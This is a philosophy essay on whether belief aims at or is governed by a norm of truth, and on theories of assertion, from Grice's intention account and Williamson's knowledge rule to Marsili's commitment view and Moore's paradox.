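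Steglich-Petersen holds that people aim at the truth about particular propositions or classes of propositions. A defender could also attribute to everyone a general goal of believing whatever is true, but Steglich-Petersen does not, and such a goal is hard to accept because so many truths are too trivial to interest anyone. On his account, Ana's belief about the murderer is therefore a belief only in the derivative sense. Velleman's cognitive systems can explain how she came to have it. But neither point explains why she would be unreasonable to reject the evidence, when rejecting it would frustrate none of her goals.

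Singh's broader objection in *What's in an Aim?* makes this gap look hard to close. Succeeding at a goal just means getting what one was after, and it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to pursue it. Singh also complains that philosophers who say that belief aims at truth blur the difference between people's aims and those of their beliefs. If aims are motives, only people can have them, and Ana had no such aim when she overheard her colleague. A defender could say that the aim explains only why false beliefs are mistaken, and leave the authority of evidence to some other theory. But explaining why people ought to follow their evidence was one of the main reasons for attributing an aim to belief.

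### Shah's dilemma

Velleman also has to explain how firmly the aim must control a belief. Evolution or upbringing may have disposed people to overestimate their own popularity, and these flattering opinions are still beliefs. Velleman answers that mechanisms that tend to produce falsehoods can influence a belief, as long as truth-seeking mechanisms also influence it. For example, a man who overestimates his popularity will probably reconsider if people stop inviting him to things.

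Nishi Shah argues that this answer leads to a dilemma, which Shah and Velleman restate. If the aim needs to have only a weak influence, Dev should be able to give the money some weight in his deliberation, as long as he also gives some to the evidence, and still expect the result to be a belief. In fact he can give the money no weight at all. If the aim must instead be strong enough to exclude every other influence, that would explain why the money plays no part in his deliberation, but the opinion he has the morning after his night with the numerologists would no longer count as a belief. Velleman was persuaded, and joined Shah in adding to the concept of belief a norm of truth that does not derive from an aim.

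Steglich-Petersen replied in 2006 that the influence need not be equally strong for all beliefs. When people deliberate about what to believe, they are guided only by the aim of truth, as far as they are aware, but beliefs they form without deliberating may be under much weaker control. In 2013, Steglich-Petersen went further and rejected an assumption behind the dilemma, that people turn to the question of truth because they grasp the concept of belief. He imagines a man called Bob who finds conflicting forecasts for the Costa Brava and wonders aloud what to believe. Bob is asking whether it is sunny there, not about his own state of mind, so only evidence about the weather is relevant. On another day, Bob asks himself whether it would be good for him to believe in an afterlife. This question is about belief, and he can treat comfort as relevant to it, but his answer will not directly give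 him a belief in an afterlife.

This is a good reply to the dilemma. It requires only the principle about aims and the obvious fact that people who want to know whether something is so are trying to get it right. But it removes some of the support for the goal account. If Dev is stopped only by what it takes to try to answer a question about the stars, the same obstacle would exist even if belief had no aim. Steglich-Petersen similarly concludes that philosophers no longer need a strong version of the aim to explain transparency. *No Epistemic Norm or Aim Needed* (2020) argues, more radically, that an analysis of conscious reasoning, combined with a commonly accepted concept of belief, is enough to explain why people can't believe whatever they want.

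### Whether belief and imagination share an ingredient

Velleman treats belief as acceptance with a particular aim, and so assumes that believing, supposing and imagining all involve acceptance. Some philosophers deny this. They argue that the phrase "regarding as true" fits all three but doesn't show that they share a component, just as taking a train and taking a photograph have little in common besides the verb. Ben regards it as true that the train leaves at eleven only in the sense that he reasons as if it did, whereas Ana thinks that it really does. People also never seem to accept something first and only later acquire the aim that makes it a belief or a supposition. If belief and supposition share no component, there is no need to look for an aim or a norm that turns acceptance into belief.

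Velleman's best evidence for a common core is the child with the imaginary trunk and the man in the cage, but other examples count against one. In an example that the Harvard handout credits to Rosen, adults who imagine a bear on the table do not run for the door, although they do not want to be eaten. Velleman replies that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the effect of imagining one. But it is not clear why the belief should have the stronger effect if believing and imagining dispose people to act in the same way.

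The critics therefore have a reasonable case against a uniform state of acceptance, but they still need to explain what it is to think that something really is so. If they say that Ana is committed to the truth of what she believes and Ben is not committed to the truth of what he supposes, they have only described the difference that Velleman set out to explain.

### What the account asks of a believer

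On Velleman's definition, belief requires more than reliably registering facts. A believer must have desires or wishes, because to accept something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy them if it were true. The acceptance must also be regulated in some way for the sake of truth.

How much self-understanding this takes depends on the form of control. Someone who intends to accept a proposition only if it is true has an intention about her own state of mind, so she must be able to think about that state. Shah and Velleman hold that a person trying to form a true acceptance must conceive of it as being regulated for truth by her present thinking, although she need not be explicitly thinking about the concept of belief. Steglich-Petersen's principle about aims seems to demand less. To try to find out whether it is raining, a person must be able to raise the question, want to get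 the answer right, and treat some things as relevant to it, all of which she can do while thinking about the weather rather than her own mind.

A theory that required every believer to have intentions about her own acceptances may demand too much of toddlers and dogs. It would face much the same objection that Shah and Velleman raise against theories on which believers must accept a norm of truth, which is that toddlers and animals lack the concepts to do so. Velleman avoids the objection by allowing the aim to belong to cognitive systems. Steglich-Petersen can say that toddlers and dogs have beliefs in the derivative sense.

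Adults could not form all their beliefs with the intention of getting them right either. Owens observes that pursuing an aim requires beliefs about how to achieve it. To get the departure time right, Ana must already believe that timetables are a good guide to when trains leave. If she could hold that belief only by intending to get it right, she would need further beliefs about how to do so, and so on without end. So some of her beliefs must come from processes she did not direct at the truth, and whether those beliefs have an aim depends on whether such processes can have one.

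## Truth as a norm governing belief

Ana sees drops on her window and, without any goal concerning the weather, comes to believe that it is raining. If the drops came from a neighbour's hose, her belief is still wrong. Normativists explain this by holding that a standard of truth applies to every belief, whatever the believer wants and however the belief arose.

### What the norm demands

Normativists have stated the standard in several ways, which differ in what they require of a believer. The table applies four of these versions to the proposition that the last train leaves at eleven.

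| Norm | If the train leaves at eleven | If the train leaves at ten |
|---|---|---|
| A belief is correct if and only if it is true | A belief that it leaves at eleven is correct | Such a belief is incorrect |
| One ought to believe a proposition only if it is true | Nothing follows | Nobody is obliged to believe it |
| One ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true | Everybody is obliged to believe it | Nobody is obliged to believe it |
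| One may believe a proposition if and only if it is true | Everybody is free to believe it | Everybody is obliged not to believe it |

The third norm is too demanding. Engel (2005), in *Truth and the Aim of Belief*, points out that it would oblige people to believe every entry in the phone book, and to believe that a garden has 235,451 blades of grass if that is the true number. Engel prefers the second norm, under which people may ignore trivial truths. Taken literally, however, the second norm implies only that nobody has to believe a falsehood, so it doesn't forbid believing one. Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi made this criticism in 2007, and it applies to the third norm too.

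Engel presumably means that people ought not to believe falsehoods. The fourth norm, which Daniel Whiting proposed, implies this without requiring anyone to believe every truth. Shah and Velleman similarly understand correctness as forbidding false beliefs and permitting true ones.

Some critics reply that "correct" sorts beliefs into true and false without prescribing anything. McHugh and Whiting, in *Recent Work on the Normativity of Belief*, suggest that normativists could point out that we criticise people who believe things that the evidence shows to be false. But this example better supports a norm about evidence than one about truth. If Ana formed a false belief by reading an outdated timetable in good faith, people would correct her without suggesting that she should have believed anything else.

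Whichever version is right, the norm can be constitutive of belief even though people often break it. A citizen who ignores a jury summons is still a citizen, and the summons applies to her because she is one. Similarly, a mental state need only be subject to the standard of truth to count as a belief, so widespread error is no evidence against normativism.

### Shah's argument from transparency

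Shah argues that a norm of truth best explains transparency. The argument has these steps:

1. When people deliberate about whether to believe something, they can treat only considerations relevant to its truth as settling the matter.
2. Outside such deliberation, wishes and other irrelevant influences can affect what people believe.
3. If belief were just a state that truth-seeking processes regulate, no single degree of regulation would explain both facts.
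4. Suppose instead that the concept of belief includes the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe something is using that concept. She therefore already applies the standard to the belief she is considering, which commits her to asking only whether it would be true.
5. Processes that form beliefs without using the concept escape this control, so wishes can influence them.
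6. Since the supposition explains both facts, the concept of belief probably includes a norm of truth.

When Dev asks himself whether to believe that the number of stars is even, he already understands that the belief would be correct only if the number is even. The billionaire's money has no bearing on whether the belief would be correct. The concept of supposing includes no such standard, so Dev can suppose for money that the number is even.

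The main objection is to the fourth step. People can usually accept a norm and knowingly violate it. McHugh and Whiting give the example of someone who accepts that she ought to assert only what is true but asserts a falsehood to make somebody happy. If Dev merely accepted a norm of truth for belief, he should be able to break it for a million dollars, perhaps with a bad conscience. To explain why he can't, Shah seems to need an implausibly tight link between accepting this norm and being moved by it. Steglich-Petersen similarly argues that adherence to a norm could not explain something as invariable as transparency. Philosophers still disagree about whether only truth matters in deciding what to believe, so it would be surprising if merely understanding the word "belief" made it impossible to consider anything else.

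Shah and Velleman answer that deliberating about whether to do something means reasoning towards a result that meets the norms for results of that kind. If Dev decided on the basis of the money, he would no longer be thinking of the result as a belief, so he would not be deliberating about whether to believe. But they apply this definition to anything that has a constitutive norm. If assertion has a constitutive norm of truth, the definition implies that nobody can deliberate about whether to tell a kind lie, yet people do. Either assertion has no such norm, or the definition does not explain why Dev is stuck.

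### Two levels of truth-directedness

Velleman's account with Shah keeps part of his earlier view. According to Shah and Velleman, to think of a state as a belief is partly to describe it as an acceptance regulated, at least to some extent, by truth-seeking processes. It is also to hold the state to the standard of being correct if and only if it is true. The standard does not follow from the description, because how a process regulates a state does not determine how the state ought to turn out.

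Shah and Velleman think that someone who calls her own acceptance a belief is adopting truth as a norm for it, not describing it further. Adopting the norm disposes her to keep the acceptance or give it up according to whether it is true. Suppose a philosopher has long regarded a colleague as an adversary, and this view has survived some opportunities to prove false. It might be a belief or a useful fantasy that spurs her to work harder. Shah and Velleman think no fact settles which it is, and that she has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth.

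People make similar decisions about their own conclusions. Someone who adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234 can treat the total as a hypothesis and check it again, or she can stop checking and believe it. If the total is wrong, she breaks no norm while she is still testing it, but she does if she believes it. The stakes can properly affect this decision, since a person who suspects a predator is in the shadows may be wise to stop testing the idea and believe it. This seems to give money a small role. If Dev had counted the stars and arrived at an even number, the million dollars might be a reason not to count again. But he has not counted them, so he has no result to treat as either a hypothesis or a belief.

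The view oddly implies that whether something is a belief is not entirely a matter of fact. Shah and Velleman accept this, and suggest that when psychologists study belief, they are really studying acceptance regulated for truth. But if such acceptance is enough to explain behavior, a critic can ask why the norm belongs to belief and not just to the way people talk about it. Their best answer is that transparency requires the norm, so their two-level view depends on Shah's argument for that claim.

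### Wedgwood's argument from correctness

Ralph Wedgwood gave an argument in 2002 that does not rely on deliberation. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, the first step is that two beliefs cannot differ in correctness unless they differ in truth. From this Wedgwood infers that in every possible situation, all true beliefs are correct and all false ones are incorrect. The second step is that a standard that necessarily applies to beliefs must be part of what belief is.

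The second step is weaker, because a necessary truth about something need not be part of its nature. Socrates necessarily belongs to the set that contains only him, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates. McHugh and Whiting make the same point about pleasure. If people ought to promote pleasure, this is presumably a necessary truth, but its necessity wouldn't show that the obligation is part of the nature of pleasure.

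Critics also question the first step. The dependence of correctness on truth supports only the conditional claim that if some belief is correct because it is true, then all true beliefs are correct. People who doubt that beliefs are ever correct in a normative sense could accept that claim.

McHugh and Whiting also describe a later argument by Wedgwood, which starts from the idea that nobody can have a belief without some rational dispositions, such as a tendency to draw obvious conclusions from it. A perfectly rational being, however, could have beliefs without any irrational dispositions. So an account of what belief is must mention rationality, which is a normative notion. Wedgwood doubts that anyone could replace this notion with a non-normative description, because any pattern of reasoning is irrational in some circumstances. For example, it is usually reasonable to conclude that a wall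 is red because it looks red, but not if you know that a red lamp is shining on it. McHugh and Whiting wonder whether someone could list such exceptions in non-normative terms. Even if nobody can, the argument supports a norm of rationality, and Wedgwood would still have to show that it derives from a norm of truth.

### Propositions that become false when someone believes them

Suppose it has just begun to rain in Ana's town, and nobody has noticed. The proposition "it is raining in Ana's town and nobody believes that it is" is then true. If people ought to believe a proposition if and only if it is true, Ana ought to believe this one. But to believe it, she has to believe that it is raining, and the proposition is then false because somebody believes that it is raining. Ana would have acquired a false belief by doing what the norm required.

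Bykvist and Hattiangadi use such cases to argue that the norm conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", since nobody can believe the proposition while it is true. Whiting's norm avoids the conflict because it never obliges anyone to believe anything. But it has the strange result that Ana is permitted to believe the proposition only until she believes it.

A simple prohibition on false beliefs does better. It applies to Ana only once she believes the proposition, and by then her belief is false, so she has broken the rule. The correctness standard also gives the right result if it applies only to beliefs people actually have, because any such belief in this proposition would be incorrect.

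Bykvist and Hattiangadi tried several other formulations, found fault with all of them, and suggested that belief may not be a normative notion. McHugh and Whiting reply that philosophers have not managed to state the principles of ethics either, and it doesn't follow that there are none. The prohibition on false beliefs seems to me a good enough formulation to answer the objection, but it makes Shah's argument harder to defend. Once Dev is convinced that the number of stars is even, he has nothing left to decide about whether to believe it, yet a rule against false beliefs would leave him free to have no belief about it. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that the only plausible truth norm is a permissive one, and that it cannot explain transparency. Shah and Velleman hold that people who deliberate about whether to believe something are committed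 to believing it if that would be correct. But then part of the explanation of transparency comes from what people are trying to do when they deliberate, not from the norm.

### Whether a norm of truth can guide anyone

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that nobody could follow a norm of truth the way drivers follow a speed limit, by looking at the speedometer and slowing down. Suppose the rule is that Ana may believe the train leaves at eleven only if it does. To follow this rule, she would first have to find out when the train leaves. But she would then already have a belief about the departure time, so the rule could not guide her in forming it.

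The usual reply is that the norm guides people indirectly. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, rejects the norm for other reasons but thinks this reply succeeds. Someone who wants to avoid false beliefs has reason to follow more specific rules, such as considering the relevant alternatives or relying only on experts. For example, Ana can check that her timetable is current before she has any view about the train. Shah and Velleman agree that people can pursue truth only through methods they think lead to it.

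McHugh and Whiting mention the bolder reply that a norm can guide people without figuring in their reasoning. If Ana forms beliefs in ways that accord with the norm because she has absorbed it, then it guides her even if she never thinks about it. Fluent speakers follow rules of grammar in much the same way. These replies show that a truth norm can influence how people inquire, but they do not explain why it should always prevail over a million dollars.

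### Papineau's denial

Papineau agrees that people often ought to have true beliefs, but holds that the reasons are always moral, personal or aesthetic. Doctors have a moral duty to learn how to cure diseases, and football fans have a personal interest in knowing when their team plays. Neither requires a special norm of belief, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't require a special norm of driving. Papineau sees nothing wrong with a false belief when nothing of value depends on the truth.

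In one of Papineau's examples, John has an untreatable cancer that is common in his family. He feels well, is confident that he doesn't have it, and never takes the simple test that would detect it. His false belief spares him distress and makes no practical difference to anyone. If he were still violating a norm of truth, we should be able to ask how much the violation weighs against his peace of mind. Papineau thinks this question has no sensible answer.

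People would still call John's belief unjustified, but Papineau compares this to calling a chess move the best one available. A player who gains nothing by winning, and whose opponent would be very upset to lose, may have no reason to make the best move. Papineau also imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose mental states track the truth and guide action as beliefs do, but who have no general rule against false ones. Even if only people who observe such a rule count as believers, this would show that schmelievers have a different practice, not that they are doing anything wrong.

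Papineau's account can also explain why the bribe fails. The biological function of beliefs is to help people choose actions that satisfy their desires. Beliefs could not do this if they changed to suit people's wishes, so evolution has made people match their beliefs to their evidence. Papineau compares this to blinking. Someone who would win a bet by not blinking may blink anyway, but it doesn't follow that she ought to.

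The drawback is that Dev's false belief is no worse than a true one would be, once he has his money. Papineau can call it incorrect, but only in the sense that it is false. A normativist could respond that truth is the standard for judging beliefs as beliefs, whether or not it gives anyone a reason to meet it. According to McHugh and Whiting, Ernest Sosa similarly compares judging beliefs with judging how well someone hunts, which people can do without approving of hunting. This response would preserve the sense in which Dev is wrong. But Papineau accepts that people judge beliefs and chess moves by such standards, and denies only that the standards by themselves determine what anyone ought to do.

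### Belief as commitment

Normativists usually treat the standard of truth as a basic fact about belief or its concept. Singh, in *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, tries to explain where the standard comes from, arguing that believers impose it on themselves. On this account, someone who believes that it is raining represents this as true, and thereby subjects that representation to the standard of being correct if and only if it is raining. Singh compares this to committing oneself to a partner, which creates new obligations. Like monogamy, the commitment to truth is exclusive, so nobody can also subject the same representation to a standard of usefulness.

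A lawyer who accepts in court that his client is innocent has not made such a commitment, so he doesn't fall short of any standard if the client is guilty. Hieronymi calls believers answerable for their beliefs, but Singh thinks this describes a result of the commitment without explaining what the commitment is.

Singh argues that the account explains the failed bribe better than Shah and Velleman's does. Someone who ignores a standard that is part of the concept of belief shows at most that she doesn't understand the concept. But Dev cannot sincerely commit himself to the truth about the stars while relying on something he knows is irrelevant to it. Wishful thinking is possible because people can fall short of a commitment they still hold.

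The comparison with other commitments raises a difficulty. People can sincerely promise to paint a fence because someone pays them to, and the promise binds them. If believing were also a matter of binding oneself, it is unclear why Dev could not bind himself for money and then try to live up to the commitment. Singh answers that a commitment made for money would not be a sincere commitment to truth. That may be right, but it assumes that truth is a special case, which the comparison was supposed to explain.

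Singh also acknowledges that the account fits explicit beliefs best. Most people believe that they are less than 143 inches tall without ever having considered it. Singh suggests that such beliefs follow easily from commitments people have already made. Ana's belief about the rain is harder to explain this way, because she got it from hearing the drops and does not seem to have committed herself to anything.

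### What the norm requires of a believer

A creature might be subject to a norm of truth without grasping it, just as a visitor is subject to a town's parking rules without having heard of them. Shah and Velleman require only that the creature accept things as true and that truth-seeking processes regulate what it accepts to some extent. Toddlers and animals can meet this condition, which makes them "believers unwittingly". But Shah and Velleman think we may not hold a creature to a standard of correctness that it has no disposition to meet. Suppose a dog runs to the door because it hears a car like its owner's, but a stranger gets out. We can say the dog had a false belief if it would then stop expecting its owner, but not if nothing it saw or heard could change its expectation.

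Deliberating about what to believe also requires the concept of belief, and Shah and Velleman hold that nobody can have this concept without already believing that some methods lead to truth. Engel adds that people who ascribe a belief to themselves must at least tacitly recognise the norm. The dog can neither deliberate about what to believe nor ascribe beliefs to itself, so Shah's explanation of why a bribe fails doesn't apply to it.

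Papineau argues that normativists need more than the claim that all believers ought to pursue the truth, since the reason they ought to might be moral or practical. To make the norm part of what belief is, normativists would have to say that believers must be aware of it and somewhat inclined to follow it, as chess players must be with the rules of chess. That condition would exclude the dog and probably most toddlers. Singh's account may exclude them too, unless committing oneself to a truth takes much less understanding than making a promise. Shah and Velleman can include them because other people apply the norm on their behalf, but then whether the dog has a belief depends partly on those people.

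## What makes an utterance an assertion

The billionaire could not buy Dev's belief about the stars, but he could easily buy a statement. Suppose he offers Dev a million dollars to tell his sister Emma that the number of stars is even. Dev doesn't need a hypnotist for this, because he can just ring Emma and say it. He can decide whether to say it by thinking about his mortgage, without asking whether the number is even.

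Even though Dev was paid, Emma can still ask him how he knows, and if an astronomer showed that the number was odd, she could tell him that he had been wrong. "I was paid to say it" would explain his remark without defending it. If the billionaire had instead paid him to say the same words as a microphone test, nobody could have objected that they were false. Whatever makes the phone call an assertion and the microphone test a mere utterance must therefore explain why truth matters to the phone call, even though it played no part in Dev's reasons for making it.

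A special word or tone of voice could not make an utterance an assertion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson pointed out that people could use any conventional sign of assertion in jokes and on stage without asserting anything. Philosophers have therefore tried to explain assertion by the speaker's intentions, the rules for the act, the responsibilities it creates, or the purpose of the practice.

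### Trying to make someone believe something

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, argues that a person who means by an utterance or gesture that something is so must intend the audience to believe it partly because they recognise that intention. Intending to produce a belief isn't enough. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief at the scene of a murder wants the detective to believe that the man did it, but hasn't told the detective anything. Nor is it enough for the audience to recognise the intention, since that recognition must help produce the belief. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make the man suspicious even if he found it by accident, but the drawing will do so only if he realises that someone is trying to inform him and not just doodling.

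Grice concluded that to mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce a belief by getting the audience to recognise that very intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia turns this into a definition of assertion with three conditions. Carla asserts to the stranger on the platform that the last train leaves at eleven if:

1. she intends her words to make him believe that it leaves at eleven;
2. she intends him to recognise that she intends this;
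3. she intends this recognition to be at least part of his reason for believing it.

Suppose Carla knows that the train leaves at ten and wants the stranger to miss it. She still has all three intentions, so the definition correctly counts her lie as an assertion. But it doesn't explain what is wrong with what she said. If the stranger believes her and misses his train, everything has gone as she intended. A follower of Grice could say that the stranger's belief is defective, and that Carla's statement is defective because she meant it to produce that belief. But people also object to false statements that nobody believed.

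Dev's case is harder for the definition. He will get his money whether or not Emma believes him, and he may expect her to laugh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar speaker, who stonewalls by repeating an assertion without hope of convincing anyone. Grice thought that a speaker must assume some chance of producing the belief. By that standard, Dev and the stonewaller mean nothing by their words, which is hard to accept.

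Kent Bach and Robert Harnish proposed a weaker condition, on which speakers express a belief by intending the hearer to take their words as a reason to think they hold it. Liars can intend this, but Dev can't if he knows that Emma already knows about the money. John Searle required only that speakers intend the hearer to understand them as undertaking that things are a certain way. Dev can intend this even if Emma laughs. But then the undertaking makes his words an assertion, whether or not he wants to be believed.

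Schiller's *Directing Thought* also focuses on speakers' intentions, but it treats assertions as a kind of directive, by which speakers try to get others to act as though something is true. Schiller builds on Robert Stalnaker's model of conversation, in which an assertion adds a proposition to a stock that the participants accept for the purposes of their exchange. People can accept something in this sense for practical reasons, so the billionaire could pay Emma to go along with what Dev says. But suppositions are also added to the stock, and Stalnaker's model does not by itself distinguish them from assertions. Something else has to explain why the stranger can object to Carla's statement because it is false, while nobody can object to Ben's supposition for that reason.

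### Williamson's rule and its rivals

In 1996 Timothy Williamson proposed that assertion is the speech act with one particular rule: "One must: assert p only if one knows p." Reinikainen's *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion* explains that this rule is constitutive in the sense that a speech act counts as an assertion only if the rule applies to it. An assertion that breaks the rule is still an assertion, so Carla can assert what she knows to be false. Dev's payment gives him a motive to break the rule but doesn't exempt him from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson compares asserting something without knowing it to giving an order without the authority to do so. Truth matters on this account because nobody can know a falsehood.

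Other standards apply to assertions, but only as they apply to actions in general. Someone who reveals a secret may say only what she knows and still do wrong, and someone who lies to save a life may be right to break the rule.

Williamson's critics have proposed less demanding rules. Some require only that the assertion be true, others only that the speaker believe it, and others only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe it.

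In one example, a lottery has a million tickets, one of which has won. You haven't seen the result, but you tell a friend, "Your ticket did not win." You believe this, and it is true, but the statement seems out of place. You could properly have said that the ticket had almost certainly lost. A larger lottery would make you less likely to be wrong, but the flat statement would seem no better. Williamson explains this by arguing that you don't know that the ticket lost.

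The second is Francesca's statement that she has a meteorite at home, made in good faith after thieves had taken it. The third comes from *Norms of Assertion*, where Lackey (2007) rejects the knowledge rule because some speakers assert what they don't know without deserving criticism. One is Stella, a teacher who believes in creationism but recognises that the evidence supports evolution. She tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. This seems to be what a good teacher should say, but Stella doesn't believe it and so doesn't know it.

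The table adds Dev's statement to these examples, assuming that the number of stars happens to be even.

| Assert something only if | Lottery | Francesca | Stella | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| you know it | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| it is true | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| you believe it | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
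| it is reasonable for you to believe it | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| *Common intuition* | *Improper* | *Proper* | *Proper* | *Improper* |

The truth rule fits the examples worst, because it makes Francesca's assertion improper even though she was careful, and Dev's proper even though he had no idea whether he was right. The rule of reasonable belief fits every example except the lottery. Its defenders can argue that the lottery statement is improper because it misleads your friend, who would naturally take it to mean that you had seen the results. General principles of helpful conversation would then explain what is wrong with the statement, and assertion would not need a stricter rule.

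Defenders of the knowledge rule have more to explain away. Williamson says that speakers like Francesca break the rule but act reasonably. Keith DeRose similarly says that their assertions are improper in a primary sense but proper in a secondary one, because the speakers have good reason to think they are following the rule. Critics reply that if people approve of anyone who reasonably thinks she knows what she asserts, it would be simpler to make that the rule. As for Stella, a defender could say that she speaks for her school, which knows how humans evolved. But her pupils don't seem to need her to speak for the school. If they ask her whether what she says is true, she can show them the evidence, whereas Dev has nothing to show Emma.

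Williamson's supporters also appeal to how people talk in conversation. Hearers often respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know?", which presupposes that the speaker does know. People who can't answer the question "Is John in his office?" usually say "I don't know", although nobody asked what they know. But hearers also ask "Are you sure?", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same reasoning would support a rule requiring certainty.

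How much evidence a speaker needs seems to depend on what is at stake. Suppose you defrost a curry that you vaguely remember making for a vegan dinner. You can tell a guest who mildly dislikes cheese that it contains none, but you shouldn't tell that to a guest with a deadly allergy to lactose. Some philosophers conclude that the rule of assertion requires more justification in some contexts than in others. But if the curry does contain cheese, what you said is false in both cases, and either guest can correct you.

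### Rules and aims

Francesca's statement about the meteorite was false, but a rule of reasonable belief permits it. Marsili explains this by treating truth as the aim of assertion instead of its rule, so her assertion was permissible but unsuccessful. Marsili suggests combining this aim with a rule of reasonable belief, because cooperative speakers have to try to say something true, and the rational way to try is to say what it is reasonable to believe.

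Marsili argues that truth is an aim of assertion, not a rule, by testing how easily people can try and fail. Competent, careful people can easily try and fail to achieve an aim, as when a good player misses a penalty, but they can't easily try and fail to follow a rule. A careful chess player, for example, doesn't accidentally move a bishop along a row. Since careful speakers sometimes say false things, truth looks like an aim.

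Basketball has a rule that seems to fail the test. A team that gains the ball in its own half must move it into the other half within eight seconds, and good players sometimes take too long. Marsili replies that these players are putting their other aims ahead of the rule, since they could always have tried a riskier pass or given up the ball. But someone who thinks that truth is a rule can make a similar reply. Francesca could have said "I had a meteorite at home this morning", or that she thought she still had one. By making the flat statement, she accepted a small risk of saying something false. The test therefore gives Marsili's view only limited support, and the contrast between Francesca and Dev supports it better.

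Experiments on ordinary judgments provide some further support. John Turri (2013) told participants about Maria, who collects watches. Her inventory lists a 1990 Rolex, so she thinks she has one, but she doesn't. Participants overwhelmingly said that Maria should not tell a guest she has one, which suggested that assertion has a rule requiring truth. Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel objected that Maria knew her inventory was sometimes wrong, and that the question should have been whether her assertion was permissible. When they changed both features, most participants gave answers that fit a rule that doesn't require truth. Markus Kneer also found that participants overwhelmingly accepted well-grounded false statements, and later found similar results in different cultures.

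Marsili and Alex Wiegmann then argued that "should" has two senses. It can concern what would achieve someone's aims, as in "you should have shot to the left", or what someone is obliged to do. They found evidence that Turri's participants had understood it in the first way. When they reworded the question to bring out the sense of obligation, participants overwhelmingly accepted the statements. People therefore seem to distinguish failing to tell the truth from breaking a rule. But the participants may have been thinking of Maria's own aim, since she presumably wanted to tell her guest the truth. The aim of assertion can cover Carla and Dev only if it belongs to the practice even when the speaker doesn't share it.

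### Having to answer for a statement

Guesses also succeed only if they are true, so an aim of truth does not distinguish assertions from guesses. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, adds that people who assert something commit themselves to its truth. On this definition, speakers assert a proposition if and only if they:

1. utter an expression whose content is that proposition;
2. thereby present the proposition as true, so that the act is correct only if the proposition is true;
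3. thereby commit themselves to the proposition.

Commitment has two parts. The first is accountability, which means that others may sanction speakers for saying something false, whether by criticizing them or just by finding them less credible. The second is a responsibility to respond when someone legitimately challenges the truth of the statement. Speakers who can't show that it is true, or refer the challenger to someone who can, have to take it back.

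Marsili gives examples in which only one part is present. In one, a man at a staff dinner says of two absent colleagues, "I bet they're in bed together", though he knows that one is working late and the other wasn't invited. If asked how he knows, he can say he was only guessing, but people who discover the truth can still criticise him for the suggestion. By contrast, someone who agrees to defend an absurd thesis for the sake of debate has to answer challenges to it, but nobody may blame her if it is false.

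The first condition excludes what speakers merely imply. If Carla tells the stranger that the train leaves at eleven, she may imply that he has time for a coffee, but she hasn't asserted it. The second condition answers an objection from Peter Pagin. Suppose someone says, "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed." They have accepted the responsibilities of asserting that Socrates never existed, but do not seem to have asserted it. What they said could be correct even if Socrates did exist, because it only reports or creates a commitment.

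Dev meets all three conditions when he rings Emma. What he does commits him, whatever his reasons. He could have avoided the commitment by saying "I guess it's even", but then he would not have told Emma what the billionaire paid him to tell her. When he tests the microphone, he doesn't present anything as true or take on a responsibility to defend anything. Carla's lie also meets the conditions. She has made herself answerable for the departure time, which is why the stranger can complain when he finds the platform empty.

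Threats work the same way as bribes. Marsili discusses Galileo, whom the Church forced to declare that the Sun revolves around the Earth. All things considered, nobody should blame him, but people excuse him precisely because they would otherwise hold him responsible for a false statement. Speakers can also avoid sanctions while remaining committed to what they said. A prank caller who lies from an isolated public phone will probably never face criticism, but anyone who identified the caller would be entitled to complain. Marsili adds that people have less reason to trust anonymous speakers because such speakers have less to lose by saying something false.

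The definition is more accurate than the intention and rule accounts about why Dev is answerable to Emma. It does not explain why speech acts with these consequences exist. It also leaves out belief, although people ordinarily take assertions to show what the speaker believes.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe it", although the sentence could easily be true. For example, Ana may not believe it is raining because she is in a windowless office. A colleague can say that it is raining but she doesn't believe it, and she can later say the same about herself in the past tense. Ben can even suppose that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it, and conclude that he will leave his umbrella at home. The absurdity arises only when speakers assert the sentence about themselves in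 the present tense.

Moore's explanation was that people imply that they believe what they assert, so Ana's second clause would contradict what she implied with the first. Max Black and Davidson later said that speakers represent themselves as believing what they assert. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea is hard to make precise. An actor who says "I'm in the biology department" on stage also represents himself, in a sense, as believing it, but the audience doesn't conclude that he does.

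The knowledge rule provides a different explanation, because nobody could follow it while asserting the sentence:

1. To assert the whole sentence properly, Ana would have to know both parts of it.
2. If she knows that it is raining, she believes that it is raining.
3. If she knows that she doesn't believe that it is raining, then she doesn't believe it.
4. So she would have to both believe and not believe that it is raining, which is impossible.

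The truth rule cannot explain the absurdity by itself, since the sentence may be true, so its defenders also appeal to general principles of conversation. A rule requiring certainty would explain the absurdity, as the knowledge rule does, and would also explain why assertions such as "It is raining, but I'm not certain that it is" strike many people as odd.

Moore's sentence shows that asserting something normally gives others the impression that the speaker believes it, not that people believe everything they assert. Carla doesn't believe that the train leaves at eleven, and her lie works only because the stranger assumes she does. She would ruin the lie by adding "but I don't believe it". Whether this also holds when the words come from a language model is a separate question.

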